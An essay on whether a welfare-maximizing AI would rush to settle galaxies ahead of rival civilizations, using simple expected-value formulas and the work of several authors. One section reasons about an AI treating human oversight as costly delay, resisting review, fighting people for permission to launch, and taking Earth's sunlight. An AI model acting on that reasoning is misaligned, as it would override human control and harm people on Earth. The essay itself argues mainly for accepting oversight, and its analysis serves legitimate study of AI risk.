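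Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, describe a similar range, in which future agents' preferences could be parallel to our own considered preferences, unrelated to them, or directly opposed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think direct opposition is unlikely, because there are far more ways to want something different from us than to want exactly the reverse. But a rival with unrelated goals could cause terrible suffering as a side effect, as people do when they farm animals for meat.

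Nobody will know $r$ in advance, so the AI has to use its expected value. Suppose it gives a rival a 50 per cent chance of being as good as itself, a 45 per cent chance of being worthless and a 5 per cent chance of being as bad as the AI is good. The expected $r$ is then 0.45, so the AI loses 0.55 of a galaxy's value for each galaxy the rival takes. The chance of cruelty accounts for only 0.05 of that loss. If the cruel rival's galaxies were ten times as bad, the same 5 per cent chance would bring the expected $r$ down to zero.

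A civilization may also be unsure how well it would use the resources itself. If it gives its descendants a 60 per cent chance of using a galaxy well and a rival a 50 per cent chance, it loses on average only a tenth of a well-used galaxy when the rival takes it first. The difference still matters to someone who expects both uses to be bad. If Ana, a pessimist in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's paper, rated human settlement at −0.2 and alien settlement at −0.5, she would rather humans settled the galaxy than aliens, but would most prefer that nobody did.

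### Well-being by design and by accident

Even a rival that is neither cruel nor indifferent could have a low $r$. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that minds built specifically to have good lives would produce much more well-being from the same resources than minds built to do a job. They don't say how much more, though the size of the difference matters a great deal.

Suppose the ratio is 1,000 to 1, and a fairly kind rival fills 99 per cent of a galaxy with contented workers and sets aside 1 per cent for minds designed to flourish. The workers add about 0.001 to $r$ and the designed minds add 0.01, so $r$ is about 0.011. This is a wonderful galaxy by ordinary standards, but a welfare-maximizing AI would count about 99 per cent of its potential as lost. If the ratio is only 2 to 1, the same galaxy has an $r$ of about 0.5.

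At the higher ratio, $r$ is roughly the share of resources that a rival deliberately devotes to well-being, minus the share it deliberately devotes to suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that even a little concern for powerless minds could therefore easily make the future good overall. But it would hardly narrow the gap between the rival and an agent that cares only about well-being.

### Do the fastest expanders care least?

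We might expect the civilizations that take the most territory to have worse values than average. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Jim Buhler (2023) observes that some values encourage expansion more than others. Agents who want to spread for its own sake will probably take more space than agents who worry about polluting it, so the largest civilizations should tend to have values that favour expansion.

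Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilization from selection between civilizations. Within a civilization, the groups keenest to expand gradually gain control of more resources, as in Hanson's account of the frontier. Buhler thinks this process is much more powerful because there is more room for it to work, but an early value lock-in would stop it, leaving only selection between civilizations.

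Buhler also argues that selection works especially strongly against concern for suffering. He imagines two groups that both value happiness, only one of which also minds suffering. If unrestricted expansion would cause $x$ units of suffering for every 10 units of value, the group that minds suffering has what he calls a disvalue penalty of $x/10$, which gives it a reason to slow down and take precautions. The other group has a penalty of zero, so it can expand without slowing down.

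One reply is Shulman's argument, described earlier, that a civilization can race first and pursue its real aims later. Buhler calls this convergent preemptive colonization and accepts that it may work for agents who want to create happy lives. But Buhler thinks it works less well for agents who want to prevent suffering, because some of their precautions can't wait. These agents have to prepare for conflict before they meet anyone, avoid building machines that suffer as they settle space, and guard against a hijacker turning their plans into something horrible. They may also doubt that anyone should settle space.

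These are good reasons to expect a delay, but a civilization with distant rivals would lose very little territory by it. If the nearest rivals are a billion light years away, a civilization that spends a million years on precautions loses about 0.3 per cent of its territory. If its precautions also make its expansion 1 per cent slower than its neighbours', it loses another 1.5 per cent. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* adds that if good engines let everyone travel at nearly the speed of light, mild and extreme expanders will spread at about the same rate. Competition between civilizations therefore mainly rules out staying at home.

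Among rivals from the same planet, however, even a short race could remove concern for suffering before anyone reached another star. If industry doubled every month, a group that paused growth for six months to check whether its machines could suffer would end up with a sixty-fourth of its rival's industry.

Selection can also build up over many generations of settlement. Suppose half of all colonies take precautions against suffering and pass this habit on, but each of these founds slightly fewer successful colonies than the others do. The table shows the share of colonies that would still take precautions, depending on how many trips it takes to cross the reachable universe.

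| Fewer successful colonies per generation | After 1 trip | After 50 trips | After 16,500 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% | 49.9% | 16% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 38% | Practically none |
| 10% | 47% | 0.5% | Practically none |

Buhler's thesis therefore holds only if there is either a large disadvantage or a very long series of short trips, with no lock-in along the way. Another commenter similarly argues that selection for grabby values requires many diverse agents competing over a long period, with the successful ones gaining influence. The commenter sees little sign of such selection so far, since the people trying to control advanced AI seem more grabby than average, but not drastically so.

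Selection against civilizations that refuse to create suffering could be much harsher if there is only one route to technological maturity. A third commenter argues that if there are many routes, these civilizations can choose another one. But if every route requires, for example, enormous numbers of suffering simulations, those that refuse will never reach maturity, and those that accept will take the territory. Nobody knows whether maturity has such a requirement.

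### Would others use what we left?

Maxime Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, considers two hypotheses about the resources humanity would leave unclaimed if it never settled space. The first is that other civilizations would take most of them. The second is that those civilizations would get about as much value from each unit as humanity would. If both are true, it matters much less whether humanity settles space, and much more how well it would behave if it did.

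People who have thought hard about this disagree even about the first hypothesis. In a passage Riché quotes, MacAskill suggests that one could reasonably put a 90 per cent chance on aliens settling the star systems we otherwise would have. Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a later post in Riché's series, gives 84 per cent as a best guess for the share that others would take, and 64 per cent as a conservative one. Both figures depend on whether one uses causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of a choice, or evidential decision theory, which also counts what the choice is evidence for. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of us, our choice is evidence that they will choose the same way.

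Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In the first, we are alone and would get 20 billion galaxies. In the second, we share the same space with 999 other civilizations and would get 20 million, all of which the others would take if we didn't. On causal reasoning, 99.9 per cent of the galaxies we can expect to get are in the first case, so others would take only about 0.1 per cent of them if we didn't. But if copies of us are a thousand times as common in the second case, and we count what all the copies would get, the totals in the two cases are equal and others would take half.

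Riché therefore finds the first hypothesis mostly wrong on purely causal reasoning. His 64 per cent comes from a 2019 analysis by Finnveden, in which humanity gets 5 per cent of the reachable universe, and 36 per cent of that share would go unused without us. He got the 84 per cent by measuring areas on a graph that Tristan Cook published in 2022, so the second digit means very little. The true figure could be higher if another intelligent species evolved on Earth after us, or lower if resources decay before anyone collects them.

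Riché's percentages describe a civilization that never launches, but a race raises the narrower question of what a civilization loses by launching late. It loses border galaxies to a rival that is already on its way. For those galaxies, the first hypothesis is true by definition, and only the second affects the loss.

### Would they use it as well as we would?

Riché's case for similar value begins with the mediocrity principle: without information that sets us apart from other civilizations, we should expect our future to be about as valuable as theirs. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* adds that whoever shapes a spacefaring civilization has won a series of contests, most of them nearly winner-take-all. The contests are first between chemistries of life, then between kinds of planet, then between species, and eventually between regions, countries, companies and people. On Earth, most of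 the influence might belong to the ten most important people in AI, or to ten thousand people if power is more widely spread.

Civilizations elsewhere might resemble ours because they faced similar pressures. Any species has to find food and avoid injury, so its members may feel something like pleasure and pain. Large projects go better when participants are honest and do their share. Civilizations that can't cooperate are also more likely to destroy themselves before they reach other stars.

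Riché says he doesn't review the arguments against this. One problem is that the winners' shared traits have little to do with how they treat the powerless. Being good at cooperating and wanting status would help them build a spacefaring civilization, but we can't infer from those traits what they would do with a trillion digital minds that can't bargain.

The mediocrity principle also applies better to humanity than to a welfare-maximizing AI. Humanity doesn't know what its descendants will want, so it is roughly as ignorant about its own future as about aliens' futures. An AI that already aims for the greatest total well-being knows something about its own future that it doesn't know about theirs. Selection can make the principle apply even less well to such an AI. If Buhler is right, all civilizations that keep competing may stop caring about suffering, and an AI whose goal was fixed before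 that happened would be the exception.

Hanson is more relaxed. In his Overcoming Bias post *What Is At Stake?*, he takes it as nearly certain that the universe will be full of complex creatures who choose to live. He thinks two things depend on us: what our descendants experience in the billion years or so (within a factor of ten) before they meet aliens, and our influence on the mix of cultures afterwards. He suggests we try to become worth imitating.

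If values can spread in this way, $r$ can still change after the border is drawn. A civilization that loses a galaxy might still persuade its new owners to treat their minds better. A creature's choice to keep living is weak evidence that its life is good, and it is no evidence about the lives of creatures that have no choice.

### Are humans a better bet than aliens?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settlement by others would probably be worse than settlement by our descendants. They argue that our considered values probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely to share them. They admit that we can only guess whether aliens would be kinder than humans.

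How much worse a rival's use would be depends on what one is trying to promote. In an exchange under *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, a participant argues that someone who values a thing only because humans value it should, to be impartial, also value what aliens value. A welfare-maximizing AI would count a galaxy of blissful creatures in full even if we found them incomprehensible, and would give no extra weight to human music or friendship. For such an AI, human descent matters only if it makes those who control the resources more likely to care about well-being.

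Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that a rival's use of the resources would be much worse than ours. His 2021 discussion of "cosmic rescues", the idea that humanity should expand partly to prevent suffering that others would cause or ignore, notes that humans have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. But they have also built factory farms, committed genocides and shown more premeditated aggression than other primates. He thinks biological aliens might plausibly care about spreading sentient life about as much as we do, with the same risk of enormous suffering.

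He also considers whether impartial concern for others is a historical accident. Aliens may have it too if it grew out of cooperation and careful reasoning, but they may not if it depends on unusual cultures, unless common economic conditions tend to produce those cultures. All of this rests on a sample of one species, and DiGiovanni's conclusion that the arguments are unlikely to be robust in either direction seems right. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason to expect $r$ to be somewhat lower than one for aliens, compared with human settlers, but no reason to expect it to be near zero.

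### When competition produces decent values

Beren Millidge, who argued that defenders have the advantage in intergalactic war, also questions whether competition destroys everything we care about. Plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, yet the ocean contains many species of them rather than a single perfect one, because when one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it. Human kindness also evolved through ruthless competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Anger at cheats and loyalty to friends help keep a group together.

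Millidge expects this to happen only if the agents are roughly equal in power, gain from dealing with each other, and can detect and punish cheating. They must remember how others behaved and communicate well enough to organize. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they wouldn't need general rules such as "don't steal". AIs might have better memories than we do and be able to read each other's thoughts, which would help them cooperate. But some might be far more powerful than the rest, or care about a single goal that leaves little to trade.

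These conditions could hold among many AIs in one solar system. They are a poor fit for a race to claim galaxies, because messages between galaxies can take millions of years and most rivals at the front meet only once. Competition there would do little to instill decent values in civilizations that set out without them. A rival's use of its galaxies therefore probably depends on how its society worked before it left home and whether its probes preserved that society's values.

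Cooperation mainly protects those who can help or retaliate. For example, people built modern trade, law and democracy while farming animals on an industrial scale. A civilization could likewise be honest with every equal it met but treat weaker beings badly, which would give a welfare-maximizing AI a reason to want its galaxies.

Distance could also make one's own use of the resources less valuable. Millidge points out that a probe billions of light years from home has to do nearly all its thinking alone, and its goals might drift. If they do, the colonies it founds would become something like rivals to the AI that sent it, and that AI would lose less by letting another civilization have those galaxies.

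### Aliens, human powers and misaligned AIs

We know least about aliens. Buhler argues in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* that predicting their values is no harder than modelling their spread, but he knew of nobody working on the problem when he wrote it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) finds that common assumptions about the motives of aliens and superintelligent AIs still need better support. An expected $r$ anywhere from slightly below zero to almost one seems defensible for aliens.

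History gives some evidence of how rival human powers would use resources. Almost every society values the happiness of its own members, so a human rival would probably put some resources to good use. Its treatment of digital minds is much harder to predict. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, different groups may divide up future resources, and events this century could fix both their shares and their values indefinitely. If so, small moral differences between today's powers could last just as long.

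A human power may also want less than it can get. If its citizens already have everything they need, another million galaxies would add very little to their lives. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that agents in this position will tend to give or trade away what they can hardly use. A welfare-maximizing AI values every extra galaxy equally, so it would readily trade for these resources and could recover some of what it lost by arriving late.

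Of these rivals, a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) is the most likely to use the resources in a way that is simply worthless. Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat it as an example of an agent indifferent to what we care about. It might still create minds that suffer and use them as tools. An AI built with almost the right goals might be worse than one with random goals, because it would know how to make minds that feel. Its makers could at least study a misaligned AI before it left Earth, which nobody can do with aliens.

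Riché concludes that if aliens would use the galaxies better than a misaligned AI from Earth, people should try to stop such an AI from settling space even if they can't stop it from taking over at home. He suggests, for example, giving early AIs a desire not to colonize space, which people could later remove from any that turned out to accept correction. Suppose aliens would take 84 per cent of what the AI left, and $r$ is 0.4 for them and zero for the AI. Keeping the AI at home would then save about a third of the territory's value, but it would save nothing if there are no aliens.

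## Would a welfare-maximizing AI rush?

A welfare-maximizing AI can use a year of waiting to improve its probes and plans, but a rival may take some of its territory in the meantime. The benefit of waiting can be compared with the expected loss using a simplified rule, which was made for this reference and is not a result from the literature.

Let $g$ be the well-being the AI would create with each galaxy it holds, $r$ the well-being a rival would create with the same galaxy, and $h$ the fraction of the AI's eventual share that passes to the rival for each year of delay. (The value ratio in the previous section is $r/g$ in these terms.) If a year's preparation raises $g$ by $\Delta g$, waiting that year pays when

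$$\Delta g > h(g - r)$$

The left side is the gain on each galaxy the AI keeps, and the right side is the loss on the galaxies that go to rivals. When $h$ is large, we have to divide the right side by $1-h$, since the AI gains only on the galaxies it keeps.

With no rivals, the galaxies lost to cosmic expansion stay empty, so $r$ is zero and $h$ is one part in 5 billion. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects a "grand strategy of haste" on these grounds.

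### Distant and nearby rivals

If the nearest rivals are aliens a billion light years away, $h$ is about 3 parts in a billion. If they would do nothing of value with their galaxies, another year of preparation is worthwhile when it improves the AI's use of its own galaxies by more than 3 parts in a billion. If the aliens' use would be as bad as the AI's is good, so that $r = -g$, the threshold only doubles, to 6 parts in a billion.

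The AI should wait to launch until it has little left to improve. Suppose it could achieve only half of its potential today and closes half of the remaining gap every century. It should then wait about 2,400 years if it has no rivals, about 2,000 years if it has worthless rivals a billion light years away, and about 1,900 years if those rivals are cruel instead.

Armstrong's *To reduce astronomical waste* (2013) similarly recommends taking plenty of time to prepare and then travelling very fast in a universe without rivals. One commenter objected that competition makes the best strategy quite different. Another replied that competitors matter only if they are near enough to stop you while you are still thinking. The arithmetic supports the reply, because $h$ can be enormous for a rival on the same planet.

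The table shows how much a one-year wait must add to $g$ to be worthwhile. The last two rows assume that two powers would split the territory equally if neither waited, and that only one of them waits.

| Rival | $h$ | Rival's use nearly as good ($r = 0.9g$) | Worthless ($r = 0$) | As bad as the AI's is good ($r = -g$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens a billion light years away | 3 in a billion | 0.3 billionths of $g$ | 3 billionths of $g$ | 6 billionths of $g$ |
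| Same planet, industry doubles yearly | 1/3 | 0.05 × $g$ | 0.5 × $g$ | 1 × $g$ |
| Same planet, industry doubles monthly | 99.95% | 205 × $g$ | 2,050 × $g$ | 4,100 × $g$ |

A year of thought might well improve the AI's plans by 5 per cent and might conceivably double their value, but it is unlikely to make them 2,000 times better unless the AI's first plan was nearly worthless.

These large values of $h$ apply while industry is growing exponentially. *3 stages of competition for the long-term future* argues that whoever owns a Dyson swarm controls the future. If so, the AI has most reason to hurry before anyone has a swarm. Once both powers can launch probes to other galaxies, a year's delay matters much less. For example, if their probes land on opposite edges of a galaxy 100,000 light years across and spread at nearly the speed of light, the power whose probe lands a year late loses about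 1/70,000 of its half.

An AI could therefore hurry to build industry and still take its time over what to do with the galaxies.

### When waiting prevents a mistake

Waiting can also lower the risk of failure. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI's launch goes so badly wrong that its whole share becomes worthless, for instance because its probes carry a faulty goal. If a year's wait lowers $p$ by $q$ and changes nothing else, it pays when

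$$q\,g > h\left[(1-p)g - r\right]$$

If the aliens are a billion light years away and their civilization has no value, the AI should wait as long as each year of delay lowers the risk by more than about 3 in a billion. At that rate, it should accept a delay of up to about 3.3 million years to lower the risk by one percentage point.

Suppose instead that the AI has a 20 per cent chance of failure if it launches now, and that one more year of testing would reduce this to 5 per cent. Against the same aliens, it would be worth waiting up to 56 million years for that improvement. Against a rival on the same planet, with industry doubling yearly, the year cuts the AI's share from a half to a third. If the rival's use is half as good as the AI's would be when successful, the expected totals are equal:

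$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.65 \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(0.95) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.5) = 0.65$$

If the rival's use of the resources is worthless, the AI does better to launch at once and accept the 20 per cent risk. A year of testing would leave it with 0.33 instead of 0.40, even if the testing removed the risk completely. A race can therefore lead an AI that reasons correctly to take a one in five chance of wasting everything it wins.

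Some mistakes, such as triggering vacuum decay, would also destroy the rival's galaxies. In the example above, the loss from such a mistake is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the AI has 50% more reason to avoid it. A competitive AI that ignored its rival's well-being would not count this extra loss.

An AI that waits at home could be destroyed. If the chance of that were one in 10,000 each year, the expected loss from a year's delay would be more than 30,000 times the loss of territory to aliens a billion light years away. This is again a reason to place backups around the Solar System, not to rush a launch to distant galaxies.

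### Launching before knowing what to value

In July 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a short forum post, *My position on "AI welfare"*, that research on the welfare of digital minds can wait. He expected the future to be worth far more than $10^{60}$ happy human lives if humanity survives and launches its probes, and he thought any near-term AI suffering would be equivalent to far fewer than $10^{20}$ such lives. He also thought there would be plenty of subjective time for the research before anyone set the probes' goals. (Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it, and a digital mind might run much faster than ours.) He later marked the claim about subjective time as the questionable part of his argument.

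A commenter replied that powers in a race might not have that time. Building probes that travel at almost the speed of light will probably take less time than working out what to do with the cosmos. A racer has to launch as soon as it solves the engineering problem, so its probes will carry values it might have rejected after more thought. It will also use most of its computing power to win the race, so it will have little left for philosophy.

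Another participant pointed out that faster probes launched later could overtake the rushed ones. This could happen if the rusher had settled for slower probes. Probes launched a million years later at 99 per cent of the speed of light would catch probes travelling at 95 per cent after about 23 million light years, and take nearly everything beyond. But the first commenter was thinking of probes already close to the limits of physics, which nobody could overtake.

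How much reflection an AI gives up by racing depends on how fast it thinks. An AI that ran 1,000 times faster than a human could fit 19 years of reflection into a week. If industry doubled monthly, it would lose about 8 per cent of its share by waiting that week. If it had already committed nine tenths of its computing power to the race, it would get only about two years of reflection for the same loss. The loss seems acceptable in both cases, provided that faster thinking can solve philosophical problems, which it may not. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario for managing the arrival of advanced AI, a co-author agreed that it may be very difficult to make AIs competent enough at philosophy, and that it won't necessarily happen by default.

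The commenter on Stein-Perlman's post also gave a reason an AI might refuse to rush. If only a very narrow range of outcomes is close to ideal, one probe with well-considered values could be worth more than a trillion probes with rushed ones. In that case, the AI should take its time even if it loses almost the whole cosmos by waiting.

The argument also works with figures less extreme than a trillion. Suppose that acting on rushed values would achieve a thousandth as much as acting on well-considered ones, and that the rival's use of resources would be worthless. With industry doubling monthly, the AI could spend almost 11 months getting its values right and still achieve more than by rushing, although its share would fall from a half to about a two-thousandth.

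If the rival is just as ignorant, the AI can wait even longer. Both would then create a thousandth of what is possible, so $g - r$ is zero and any improvement justifies waiting, however much territory the AI loses. The reason to race therefore seems weakest for an AI that knows very little about what is valuable and faces a rival that knows no more. An AI with firm views about what is valuable either has a larger $g - r$ or believes that it does.

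An AI that doubts its values has a reason to wait only if it expects to resolve some of the doubt. Suppose it gives even odds to two theories of well-being. Under one, a galaxy should hold vast numbers of simple, blissful minds, and under the other, fewer minds with rich and varied lives. Following the correct theory is worth 1 per galaxy, and following the wrong one is worth 0.1. If the AI chooses today, the expected value is 0.55 per galaxy. If reflection would give it a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the expected value after reflection is 0.91.

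That improvement justifies a delay of up to 155 million years if the rivals are aliens a billion light years away who would do no good with the resources. If such a rival is on the same planet, it justifies a delay of about 14 months with yearly doublings, or five weeks with monthly ones. If reflection would leave the odds at 50:50, it justifies no delay. The doubt still weakens the case for racing, because it lowers the AI's estimate of $g$, and therefore its estimate of what would be lost to a rival that does some good.

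The AI also has to judge how much it still has to learn, and it could easily get this wrong. An AI that stops finding improvements may have found the right values, or it may be unable to see what is wrong with the ones it has. When a year of delay loses 3 parts in a billion, even a small chance that it is missing a flaw is enough reason to keep looking.

### Claiming now and deciding later

An AI might avoid the dilemma by sending probes that only hold territory and await instructions, an option Carl Shulman included in his argument for racing first. Holding a galaxy without using it wastes little, because stars radiate away only a small fraction of their mass as light.

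Despite the message delay, the AI could keep thinking after it launched a probe, because its signals would travel faster than the probe. A probe moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light years away 10 million years after a signal sent at its launch. The AI could therefore think for 10 million years and still have its decision arrive with the probe. For Andromeda it would have about 25,000 years, and for a star ten light years away about five weeks. If it took longer, the probe would have to wait for its instructions. Aeon's *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not* estimates that a civilization launching today would take over galaxies at the fastest rate about 19 billion years from now, so probes would not need instructions for most of the territory for a very long time.

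Faster probes leave less time to send orders after them. Over a billion light years, the margin falls from 10 million years at 99 per cent of the speed of light to 500 years at a Lorentz factor of 1,000. Orders also have to leave before cosmic expansion puts their destination out of reach. For the most distant galaxies that a coasting probe could reach at 99 per cent of the speed of light, that deadline is roughly 3 billion years away.

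Two-way communication with a distant probe is much harder. If a probe a billion light years away finds something its orders don't cover, it has to wait at least 2 billion years for an answer. So it needs enough judgement to deal with a rival or a rebellion by itself, but a machine with that much judgement might also decide that its orders are wrong.

Forged orders are more dangerous than slow ones. Someone who stole the AI's cryptographic keys, or found a way to imitate its messages, could take over every galaxy it held. Let $k$ be the yearly chance of such a theft. By claiming now, the AI avoids losing a fraction $h$ of its territory each year but exposes all of it to the risk $k$. If the thief would use the galaxies about as well as the rival, claiming now is better than waiting only if

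$$k < h$$

$k$ includes only the risk the AI adds by controlling probes from a distance, since a thief might also corrupt the AI while it waited at home. Against aliens a billion light years away, claiming now is better than waiting only if the yearly chance of theft is below 3 in a billion. If the chance were one in a million, a theft within 10 million years would be almost certain. Against a rival on the same planet, $h$ might be a third, and claiming now would be better than waiting even with poor security. Claiming now and deciding later is hardest to justify against distant aliens, because so little is lost by waiting.

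Genuine orders could also be bad. Error correction can keep a probe's instructions intact, but the sender has no original to compare itself with. Ten million years is more than 30 times as long as our species has existed, and whoever holds the keys by then may want something very different. A probe that obeys any valid order will obey that sender too. The AI could guard against this by listing things that no later order may authorize, such as creating enormous suffering, but it would have to decide on each item before launch.

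Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) makes a related proposal that runs into the same difficulty. Every probe that leaves the Solar System would carry a guardian AI, more powerful than anything else in the new settlement. It would stop the settlers from seizing others' territory, building weapons that could destroy the universe, or creating astronomical suffering, and would otherwise leave them alone. No probe could leave the settlement without a copy of the guardian. Legitimate authorities could update the guardians, for example when someone discovered a new danger.

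The guardian's rules could be so hard to change that one generation's mistakes become permanent, or so easy to change that people with bad intentions rewrite them. Forethought therefore accepts delaying the first launches until people have chosen the design and rules carefully, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature and the dangers are better known. It would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only its narrow rules. Leaving decisions for later still requires someone to settle who may make them, which may be one of the harder questions.

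The guardians could also share a bug. If any given design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, using one design everywhere means a 1 per cent chance that all the guardians fail together. With 100 independent designs, total failure becomes practically impossible, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one design fails. Variety is therefore safer if a failure stays in its own region, but less safe than a single design if one rogue settlement can destroy everyone.

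Rivals who see the launch might not care that the probes are only holding territory, because they can't easily verify the instruction to wait and they lose the galaxies either way. A commenter on *To reduce astronomical waste* expects that others might use their resources to stop such launches, or block later probes from passing through space they have already settled. The commenter also thinks that fear of one AI gaining control of everything would drive people to settle other stars before it could. An AI could reduce this fear by instructing its probes to reserve a share of each galaxy for its rivals and letting those rivals inspect the probes.

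### What haste would mean for people on Earth

An AI might come to see human oversight as a delay, because people would want to check its plans, argue about them and perhaps refuse. Even if a year's delay loses only 3 parts in a billion of the future's value, an agent that adds up total well-being would count that as a large loss. If the future is worth $10^{60}$ happy lives, the expected loss from one second of delay is about $10^{44}$ lives, vastly more than the population of Earth.

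The same enormous stakes also give the AI a reason to accept oversight. If the only rivals were aliens a billion light years away, a ten-year review would reduce the AI's territory by about 3 parts in 100 million. For refusal to make sense on those grounds, the AI would have to be more than 99.999997 per cent sure that people would not catch an error that would otherwise ruin everything. Few agents could justify that much confidence, though an AI with a faulty goal might well have it.

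Fighting people for permission to leave would also be far too risky for the AI. If an attempt to seize control had a 1 per cent chance of getting the AI destroyed, the attempt would have to avoid more than 3 million years of delay to be worthwhile.

A rival AI on Earth could overturn this conclusion. Suppose industry doubled monthly and two AIs had equal shares. If one paused for a one-month review while the other kept growing, its share would fall from a half to a third. If it thought its rival's use of resources worthless, it would accept the review only if it expected its own use to improve by at least half. The pressure to escape oversight would therefore come mainly from competitors on Earth, and people could remove much of it by reviewing every competitor for the same length of time, since the reviews would then not reduce any competitor's share.

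In these calculations, a pure welfare-maximizer values consent only as a way to catch errors or avoid a fight. Earth receives about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output, so leaving it that sunlight would add only about ten microseconds to a launch that uses six hours of the Sun's power. By the arithmetic above, those ten microseconds are still worth about $10^{39}$ lives, so a strict maximizer that had nothing to fear from people would take the sunlight. It would hold back if it saw more than about a one in $10^{21}$ chance that people could ruin its plans in response, but this would protect people only while they could still do such harm.

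Reliable protection would need something besides the sum of well-being, such as a rule against acting without consent, or a goal that includes remaining under human control. People may also reject the goal of maximizing total well-being. Another commenter on *To reduce astronomical waste* asked whether anyone had established that people value huge numbers of future lives in proportion to their number, and thought we should decide what we want before arguing about how to get it. An AI that began expanding into space without asking people would make that decision for them.

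No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI systems would behave this way. Researchers could give an AI agent a long task that requires human approval, vary how much territory a simulated rival gained while the agent waited, and record when the agent tried to skip the approval. Such a test could reveal this tendency in current systems, but it would be weak evidence about a far more capable AI with a real chance of reaching other galaxies.

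### When each side thinks the other is worse

The analysis so far holds the rival's behaviour fixed. In a real race, the rival is making the same calculation, and it may think as poorly of the AI's values as the AI does of the rival's.

Suppose two powers on one planet, A and B, can each launch now or wait a year. Waiting raises the value of a power's own use of territory from 0.8 to 1 per unit. If both launch now or both wait, each gets half the territory. If only one waits, it gets a third. The table shows the total value from A's point of view, depending on how much A values a unit of territory in B's hands. The same values apply to B with the roles reversed.

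| Value A gives to B's use | Both wait | A rushes, B waits | A waits, B rushes | Both rush | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Both rush |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.55 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | Both wait |

In the top row, each power does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 0.40 instead of 0.50. Without an agreement, the powers will race if the value is below 0.2 and won't if it is above 0.4. Between those values, the result depends on whether each power trusts the other to wait. A power that expects the other to rush will rush too, even though both would rather wait.

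Each power's low opinion of the other could be mistaken. If both are equally good, they lose a fifth of what they could have achieved by rushing. When two AIs both aim for the greatest total well-being and disagree only about facts, such as which digital minds can feel, they can't both be right that the other's use is worse. An AI that knows its rival is as capable and careful as itself should treat the disagreement as evidence that it may be wrong. If it gives even odds to each side being right, then on average $g$ equals $r$ and it has no reason to race. This argument doesn't apply to a rival with entirely different goals, such as an AI that wants paperclips and is indifferent to well-being.

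Two AIs that reason in very similar ways might also avoid the race without communicating. The commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggests that very advanced AIs might treat their choices as linked, because any reasoning that leads one to rush will lead the other to rush too. The only realistic outcomes are then that both rush, which yields 0.40, or that both wait, which yields 0.50, so both wait. Relying on this would be risky between AIs with different designs, or between an AI and a human government.

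80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that serious delays to space expansion can require an unrealistic amount of agreement between countries, because moving first has commercial and military advantages. It suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property in space. Forethought similarly suggests that countries would feel less need to race to build AGI if they were assured of keeping their sovereignty afterwards.

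Assurances about how each side will use its territory could have the same effect. Suppose that, in the top row of the table, each power commits to spending the same fraction of what it wins on the other's aims. If both wait, neither loses anything, because each gets back as much as it gives. If the fraction is more than a sixth, neither gains by rushing while the other waits. If it is more than a third, each does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

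Neither side can easily check that the other is keeping its promise. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on minds designed for pure happiness, and in return Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running the happy minds probably looks much like one running copies of Earl. Even if someone discovers Andy's cheating at once, the news will take 2 million years to reach Earl, who will have kept his side of the bargain all that time.
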